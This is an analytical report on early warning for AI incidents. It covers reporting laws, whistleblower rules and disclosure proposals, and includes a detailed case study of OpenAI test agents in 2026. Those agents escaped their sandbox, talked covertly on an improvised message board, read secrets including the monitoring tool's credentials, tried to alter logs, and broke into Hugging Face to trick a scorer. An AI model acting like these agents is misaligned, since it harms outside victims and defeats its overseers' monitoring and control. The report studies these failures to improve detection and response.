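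OpenAI has since loosened its test for police referrals. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, means or time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rule. In her letter, dated 26 February 2026, she dates work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the new rule was also in use by then, applying it to accounts that OpenAI had already banned might have identified this one in time.

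Two objections to a looser rule are that it invades privacy and that it sends the police after harmless people. OpenAI describes referrals as a balance between public safety and the privacy of its users, most of whom do nothing dangerous. Many people write about violence only because they are working on a novel, or because they are angry or frightened and want to talk. A false report could bring armed officers to the home of someone in distress. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and then neither the company nor anyone else will see the warning signs.

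False reports are hard to avoid when a service has many users. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 100 of them will write something worrying and then commit a serious attack within a year.

| Rule | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 20%, wrongly reports 1 in 5 million | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

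These rates are invented, but any looser rule would involve a similar trade-off. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1.6% chance of a mass shooting easily justifies having an officer check police records, but it may not justify searching a home. The records would also be a largely independent signal, since they might include earlier calls to the address or a firearms licence, which a chatbot company cannot see. If the police found something 16 times as likely to appear in a dangerous person's records as in a harmless person's, the probability would rise from 1.6% to about 20%.

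One shooting is not enough to determine where the threshold should be. To judge how strong a warning the account was, and not just how obvious it looks now, OpenAI would have to count the similar accounts it had banned that were not followed by violence. The company has promised to work on the transparency of its reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many accounts it bans for violent content, how many it refers to the police and how often the police find a real danger. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the shooting, Tom's Hardware reports.

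### Employees

Employees can see things that never appear in a log, such as a manager telling them to ignore an alarm. They can report what they see the same day, but many wait or stay silent because they might lose their jobs.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars companies that train the most powerful models from punishing covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

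The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who happens to find the same evidence may not qualify. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that such late changes left the law much weaker than it appears. Excluding contractors especially weakens early warning if they do the testing or read the flagged conversations.

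### Near misses

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

If that ratio held at an AI company that has one serious accident every three years, the company would have about 100 near misses a year, or roughly two a week. At that rate, the CUSUM test in the earlier example took about five weeks to detect a doubling. Someone who counted only accidents could take a decade to notice that they were happening every 18 months instead of every three years. But the ratio comes from medicine, and nobody knows whether AI has a similar one.

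Reformers most often suggest the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for AI. Pilots and other aviation staff have used it since 1975 to report mistakes and close calls, and it has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to who runs it. The reports go to NASA, which cannot fine anybody, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish the people who sent them.

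A version of aviation's reporting programme for American railways did badly. It had the same confidentiality and NASA also ran it, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may turn out more like the railways than like aviation. Developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no trade unions, which help run another of aviation's reporting programmes. Harm from AI is also spread across many industries, so the people who see a near miss may work for a hospital or a bank that has never dealt with the developer.

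Voluntary reporting can also miss incidents and produce data that analysts cannot compare, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in healthcare. CSET recommends combining voluntary reports with compulsory ones and reports from the public. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

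### Victims, security firms and the news

The victim of an attack may notice it before the AI's developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its July intrusion days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as KQED reported. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had broken in. A victim sees the damage and perhaps some of the intruder's tools, while the developer has the record of what its model did, so the two sources are valuable together. They are also reasonably independent, unless the victim is repeating what the developer told it.

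Security firms and government agencies can compare evidence from many victims. The August warning about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers drew on such evidence. But a script rarely shows which model wrote it, and a human could have written the same one. Investigators may therefore record an AI-assisted attack as ordinary crime, which would make AI incidents look rarer than they are.

The media also find cases that companies have not disclosed. Mission Local notes that Reuters connected OpenAI to a May 2026 incident in which agents took over a German website.

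The OECD's incident monitor gets its news reports from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. AI models sort about 1,000 AI-related events daily into incidents, hazards and everything else. The OECD's description of the monitor puts the number of incidents and hazards at about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another, so comparisons over time need care. The monitor is also likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so one long-running story could look like several incidents.

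The AI Incident Database relies on the public to submit cases, which editors then check. Wei and Heim call such databases a good first step but find that they often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry and government contribute little. Most leading contributors come from civil society.

Incident databases are too slow for most event warnings. The Australian prime minister made the Medicare breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, so even a database that added the case within an hour of his announcement would have been more than three months late. These databases are better for estimating the base rate of a type of harm, though they count only cases that reached the news.

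### What starts the legal clock

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The rules differ in how long a company has to report and in what it must know before that period begins.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
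| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
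| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary, for companies that sign it | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |

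The European dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education and policing (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay covers the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so the duty to report incidents involving those systems has little to apply to until those rules take effect. The timetable for general-purpose models is largely unchanged, according to ComplexDiscovery. Under the amendment, the European Commission's AI Office receives serious-incident reports for the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

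California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but the states also differ in when that period begins. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while New York requires one once there is a reasonable belief that it has. If an engineer finds alarming logs on 1 March and the company takes 30 days to confirm that they show an incident, its deadline in California is 15 April, while in New York it is 4 March if the logs already justified a reasonable belief. A company can therefore postpone its California deadline by investigating slowly, but has less to gain from doing so in New York.

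New York opened its reporting portal on 10 November, and the largest developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public in both states can also report suspected incidents. The 24-hour notice goes to the police or another suitable authority, and in New York the company must still file its 72-hour report.

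Neither deadline would have helped much with the Medicare breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, Australian time, so a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's, both well before the email of 10 September. But the report would have gone to a state office in America, and a deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and testing is more relevant to that delay.

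OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach anyway. California, New York and Illinois, whose similar law also takes effect in 2027, define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- access to or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that leads to death or injury;
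- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it does not have to cause harm. According to Mission Local, a California official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

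A company may need a long investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws make reporting depend on answers that the reports are supposed to help provide. They would instead require reports of anything likely to change the government's understanding of the danger, such as an unexpected ability to carry out cyberattacks or a failed safeguard. Companies could send a short notice first and the details later.

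A broader definition would bring in more reports of little value, and an office with few staff might miss the important ones. But a narrow definition can let companies avoid reporting harmful incidents. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

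One requirement in SB 53 applies even when no incident has occurred. The largest developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A developer could use a summary to report that an agent keeps probing outside servers before it gets into one. But with three months between summaries, the report could also arrive long after the break-in, and the developer decides what to include. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

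## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents under test left their isolated environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies later published dated accounts, which can be used to work out what warning signs OpenAI's staff had seen and how much time they had to act on each one.

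The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers. A research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found in its own reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to such tests.

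Researchers from METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by cheating. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

### The dates

The last column counts from 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

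| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | Days from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff see an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call responders, who let the test continue | 14 before |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service fails, an alert follows, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI's incident responders | 6 before |
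| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after partial fixes | OpenAI | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | The public | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's responders | 8 after |
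| 20 July | The two companies establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Both companies | 9 after |

On 9 July, agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. For that customer, the lead times were slightly shorter, at 44, 12 and 4 days.

Agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May, so outsiders were already affected when the first warning sign appeared. OpenAI found no evidence that the account use was connected with the July intrusion.

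### A note, a scan and an outage

On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. The agent put the note in an internal service that supplied software packages to the tests. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board.

A request for a missing file is weak evidence of danger. The unauthorised internet access that the internal team saw in late May was much stronger evidence, because it showed that the isolation had failed. That alone justified emailing the security staff and checking how the agents had got out. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so even if the team reported what it saw, the important part did not reach them.

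With 46 days left, OpenAI also had time for slower measures, such as changing how it trained the model. Its later review found that agents' probing of their surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. A prompt report in May might have led someone to look for these increases while training was still under way.

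The alert on 27 June was harder to interpret. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to move through the network. They advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a plausible one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The scan by itself would then have a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

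The message board was more suspicious, because agents working on separate tasks did not need one. A minimally disruptive response would have been to pause the run for a few hours and ask the research staff whether they had seen anything similar. The responders might also have inspected the package service more closely. Agents had obtained administrator access to it the evening before, but OpenAI's staff did not discover this until 5 July.

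They discovered it because the agents overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the supplier. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk by the company's researchers in August, reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

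But the repairs fixed a flaw in the software, not the agents' tendency to look for one. Rebuilding the service erased the message board only as a side effect. At about 13:00 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. These near misses suggested that the tendency remained. The tests resumed the next day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

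The smallest precaution after the outage would have been to keep the cybersecurity tests switched off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour. Even a much larger response might have been quick enough. After 20 July, OpenAI took five days to stop all training and use of the main model. If it had started on 5 July, it would have finished on 10 July, a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, though a day too late for Modal's customer.

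### What the signs meant together

A rough calculation shows how much the responders missed by seeing these signs separately. Suppose the chance that agents would break into another company that summer was 1% before any of the signs appeared. Suppose also that the late-May observation and the July outage each had a likelihood ratio of 10, the June alert had a ratio of 5, and the errors in the three signs were independent.

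| Signs known | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| June alert only | 5% |
| Late-May observation only | 9% |
| July outage only | 9% |
| Late May and June | 34% |
| Late May and July | 50% |
| All three | 83% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. If every ratio were half as large, all three signs together would still give 39%.

Under the cost-loss rule, a pause that would do a tenth as much harm as it would avert is worthwhile when the probability of an incident is above 10%. None of the three signs alone would have justified such a pause, but any two together would have. On these figures, the responders' decision on 27 June was defensible if they knew only about their own alert. If the team that had seen the internet access in May had told them about it, the same decision would have been a bad one.

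The signs came from fairly separate data. Staff watched what agents did, a security tool monitored the network, and a service stopped working. A harmless surge in traffic could have caused the outage without setting off the network alert. The June and July signs were less separate, because both involved the same package service and agents in the same type of test.

The main thing the three signs shared may have been a theory, that the test environment would contain whatever the agents did. If staff assumed this, all three could look like curiosities inside a closed system. Under the independence test described earlier, the signs would then be independent in data but not in theory, and probably not in funder either, since OpenAI paid for both the tests and the monitoring.

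Different groups each had some of the warnings, as the CIA and the FBI did before September 11. OpenAI's case was simpler because the groups all worked for one company and no secrecy law stopped them from sharing information.

### The victim's detection

Hugging Face's detection was the most independent signal. It came from another company's records, software and staff, and it did not depend on any assumption about how secure OpenAI's tests were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise. The company discovered the intrusion by connecting several of those signals.

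Hugging Face took longer than it should have to recognise the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later found that several layers of its security had produced signals, but their priority stayed too low, and nobody put them together while the attack was growing. About two-thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

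During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what it thought would normally take days. It now advises other defenders to choose and check an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need it.

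Hugging Face's public notice on 16 July was too late to protect Hugging Face, but it was a useful event warning for AI developers. It described an attack by autonomous agents running on an unknown model. Any developer testing its models' hacking skills could have searched its logs that day for contact with Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

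On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A search of the logs on 16 July could have prevented this if it had led OpenAI to stop the tests. The sensor credentials might have let agents interfere with later alarms.

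The alert on 19 July concerned this attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. Responders discovered the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Three such matches would be extremely unlikely if the incidents were unrelated. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

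### Is this only obvious afterwards?

Because of hindsight bias, anyone who knows how July ended is likely to find the May notes more ominous than they seemed at the time. OpenAI has also not published how often similar signs appeared with no harm afterwards. If its hacking tests set off dozens of network alerts a month, stopping after every one would have made the tests almost impossible to run, which is a fair defence of the responders on 27 June.

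Hindsight is a weaker defence for how the late-May observation was handled. Agents were using the internet without permission, which showed that their isolation had failed. That was worth reporting even if nobody could foresee an attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight also doesn't explain why the leaders handling the July outage knew nothing about a message board that two groups of their colleagues had already noticed.

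OpenAI mostly concedes the point. It writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead. By writing "should", OpenAI admits that staff had enough evidence to justify an earlier response, not just that one was possible.

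An earlier response might still have failed. When OpenAI responded on 5 July, its fixes kept the agents off the internet for less than two days after the service came back. A security team that heard about the internet access in May might likewise have closed one route and carried on. To prevent the intrusion, someone would probably have had to keep the tests off until they understood why the agents kept looking for a way out.

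### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that read many of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI did not use this software on the tests that led to the intrusion, but now requires it for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools.

The monitors are meant to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

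This rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and the agents started reading the stored secrets at 14:43. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the new limits had applied to that alert, even staff who used the full hour would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents started reading the secrets.

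OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because when OpenAI reviewed old records, it tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI has not published how many alerts the monitors produce or how many are false, so outsiders cannot judge the risk of alarm fatigue.

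These monitors depend on what a model writes down, but in this case the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They tried to alter records of their actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts affected the logs its monitors read. To get more independent signals, the company is also adding sensors to its machines and network, as well as tripwires, which are decoys that trigger an alarm when touched.

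OpenAI's staff had seen signs of danger 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in, and even a day's notice would be enough for a company that can stop a test within an hour. Better detection alone would therefore not have fixed what went wrong, so the changes to incident response are at least as important. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which will include attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. The late-May observation would have fallen under both categories.

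The company also plans to specify which teams must take part, who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it. A rule about restarting would have been most useful on 7 July. If whoever approved the restart had been required to ask every team for related observations, someone might have mentioned the message board. OpenAI has not promised to require this, and it was still developing the escalation rules when it published the report.

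Other changes limit what agents can reach. OpenAI has restricted network access from its research systems and put separate barriers around risky tests, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out. It paused some training to make these changes, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

### What outsiders found missing

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions, but developers can change them. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot judge how much the instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying at any cost, or whether they set any limits. OpenAI did not answer her question about this. She also found OpenAI's technical report less detailed than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems.

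For early warning, the biggest gap in OpenAI's account is the late-May observation. OpenAI does not identify the team that made it, or explain whom the team told and why the news went no further. The company is still reviewing how its processes affected the response. Until it publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the team failed to see the danger, had no obvious person to tell, or told someone who did nothing, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

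OpenAI remains the only source for much of what its staff knew and when. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their work gives a largely separate account of what the agents did, but it covers events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the late-May observation and OpenAI's detection on 19 July.

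Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. European rules on reporting serious incidents may not cover the research model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes.

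## Getting a warning to someone who will act

The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had never heard about the agents' message board, although some of their colleagues had. Those leaders had no warning of it under Grabo's rule that a warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker. She adds that the policymaker "must know that he has been warned".

People easily neglect the second half of the rule. Grabo describes reports that put the ominous phrase deep inside a long factual discussion, though a busy official might read only the first paragraph. After a disaster, an agency would collect such phrases from weeks of its publications to show how well it had done. Editors and other agencies also weakened warnings by adding qualifications. Even a plain statement that an enemy can attack if he chooses may reassure the reader, because it suggests that the enemy has not yet decided.

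An engineer who writes that agents "could in principle reach outside servers" has the same problem. Readers would be much less likely to misread a message that began, "Agents reached the internet without permission on Tuesday, we don't know how, and we want the tests stopped until we do."

Within one company, clear rules about who must tell whom could fix much of this. It is harder to get a warning from a company to a government, or to a rival with the same problem. Four proposals since 2024 address warnings sent outside the company.

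### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

People who find a flaw in software often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this practice to AI after interviewing 66 experts. Their scheme covers model abilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security, many of which also have good uses.

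The finder who notices the ability may be the developer's own testing team, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator ranks reports by seriousness and passes the important ones to defenders, who decide what to do. Defenders include a lead agency for each kind of danger, AI companies, cloud providers and specialists such as firms that make DNA to order.

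In one of their examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then work with the developer, using the same model to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little.

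The story ends well because defenders have that year. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that defenders get time only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, real defenders might have about half as long.

### Buffers borrowed from banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against riskier assets and began to watch for risks building up across many banks at once. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar system for the models that AI developers use internally, which most existing rules barely cover.

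In one layer of the system, people who find a problem report it to a coordinator, who passes the report to working groups on cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group has a plan written in advance, with steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. The groups take extreme cases to the National Security Council. Staff from AI labs can serve in these groups but must step aside when they have a conflict of interest.

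The other layer can tighten controls before anyone reports a problem. It gives every model three scores.

| Score | What it measures | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | How much damage the model could do if it misbehaved | Training compute × autonomy × reach, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Cumulative red-team hours | How thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults | Hours of testing × the testers' independence × their access, added up over all testers |
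| Alignment robustness | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure | Results from a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

A bad score brings stricter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more independent audits. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour through its ordinary public interface counts as a fifth of an hour. A developer that gives independent testers 1,000 hours of public-interface access would get credit for at most 200 hours.

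The damage score understates the danger of a capable model in an isolated test environment if the isolation fails, as it did at OpenAI. Suppose a developer's newest model used 100 units of compute and has an autonomy of 0.9, but its isolation gives it a reach of only 0.01. It scores 0.9, while an older model in wide use, with 50 units of compute and 0.5 for both autonomy and reach, scores 12.5. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models, but even a minimum of 0.05 would raise the newest model's score only to 4.5. The coordinator would also recalculate the score when a model's reach changed, if somebody reported the change.

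The most original part of the system is a signal that no single lab could produce. It fires when the same type of jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, works on models from two or more labs within a reporting period, or when several labs cross a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. Two pieces of evidence are usually worth less if they share a source, but a shared source makes a jailbreak more worrying, because whatever made two labs' models vulnerable may affect other labs' models too. Labs crossing a threshold together should be interpreted more carefully, because they may have used the same faulty test. Mehta includes shared tests among the links between labs that the coordinator should track, along with shared training data, cloud providers and software tools.

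Mehta bases the basic level of control on scores over the past few weeks or quarters, so a developer gains little by timing a release or a test to look good on one day. But if a model crosses a threshold announced in advance, controls tighten at once.

### When to involve other countries

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a flowchart for deciding when one country should involve others in an AI incident. Whoever assesses the incident first checks that it involves AI and falls within scope, then compares it with a short list of dangers that warrant immediate escalation. If the incident matches none of them, the assessor judges how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could become irreversible. The result is an escalation that mobilises other countries, an alert that offers information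 or support, or no action.

The immediate dangers include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Each counts even without proof of harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but usually cannot see what the thief does next, so a rule that required confirmed harm might not apply until the harm was irreversible. Gomez and colleagues would also count small incidents together if they shared a cause and happened within a set period.

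They tried the criteria on ten real cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The five included the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The three apparently included the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI banned a user but did not warn the police. The reasoning was that the AI system might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. This makes sense for deciding when to call other governments, but someone still needs to collect failed warnings so that people can learn from them.

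The cases also showed that developers can't detect every incident. A disinformation campaign linked to Russian military intelligence produced no signal in any developer's systems, but intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors detected it. An international system that relied on developers alone would have missed it, so Gomez and colleagues want arrangements with these groups in place beforehand. They leave open which institutions would run the international response.

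### A weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a weekly AI risks council in her essay *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 25 August 2026). Technical leaders from the main American AI labs and the government's top intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what they should do if it were true.

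Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in what members know, and steps to reduce the danger. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. At CISA she had used a similar arrangement, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, to get rival companies to share information about threats, but she writes that it lacked the regular schedule and the consequences now needed for AI.

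This design fits Grabo's rule best of the four, because a named official who receives an assessment every week would find it hard to claim they hadn't been told.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Independence from developers | Legal power | When evidence is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Depends on how soon the finder reports | Outsiders can report, but developers see most of the evidence | Congress would create the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties | Defenders check the finding themselves |
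| Two-layer system | Immediate for preset triggers, weeks or months for other scores | Working groups are independent, but many scores rest on developers' data | A voluntary trial, meant to lead to a law | Less testing brings stricter controls |
| International escalation | Immediate for listed dangers | Depends on who applies the criteria | None of its own | Listed dangers count before anyone confirms harm |
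| AI risks council | Up to a week's wait for a meeting | Labs help write the assessment, and an official decides | Existing government powers | Members plan for the worst plausible explanation |

Mehta's way of handling incomplete evidence is probably the most useful for developers, because it gives them a reason to test. A company that has tested little faces stricter controls until it has tested more, whereas under the other designs it would only have little to report.

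A weekly meeting would have been fast enough to come before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered on Sunday 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and the break-in began the following Saturday. A council that met on any weekday would have met in between, though only a Monday meeting would have come before OpenAI restarted its tests. The council would have met about six times between the observation in late May and the break-in.

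However, someone at OpenAI would have had to tell the council. All four designs depend heavily on developers for the earliest signs. An outside route can replace an internal one only if the engineer who sees the sign is allowed to report through it directly.

### What exists in December 2026

None of the four designs is in operation, though parts of them exist. O'Brien and colleagues were able to build on a 2023 executive order that required American developers to report some test results to the government, but President Trump has since revoked the order. California and the European Union now require reports of some serious incidents by the deadlines described earlier.

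The nearest American equivalent to an early-warning route is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, the National Security Agency and CISA use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities that need review. The government then asks developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before release, but participation is voluntary. Trump had dropped a previous version of the order hours before its planned signing, and the new one shortened the review, according to Easterly (2026) in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*.

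The order also creates a clearing-house, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. It resembles the coordinator in the 2024 proposal but has a narrower scope. It is unclear whether it would handle a report that a model could help build a biological weapon or had escaped its test environment.

Officials finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile* reports that the largest American labs reviewed it at the White House three days later, and that much of it was classified. The administration later refused to publish it, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*, so outsiders cannot tell what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the tests. A review before release would also have been little help with the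 research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

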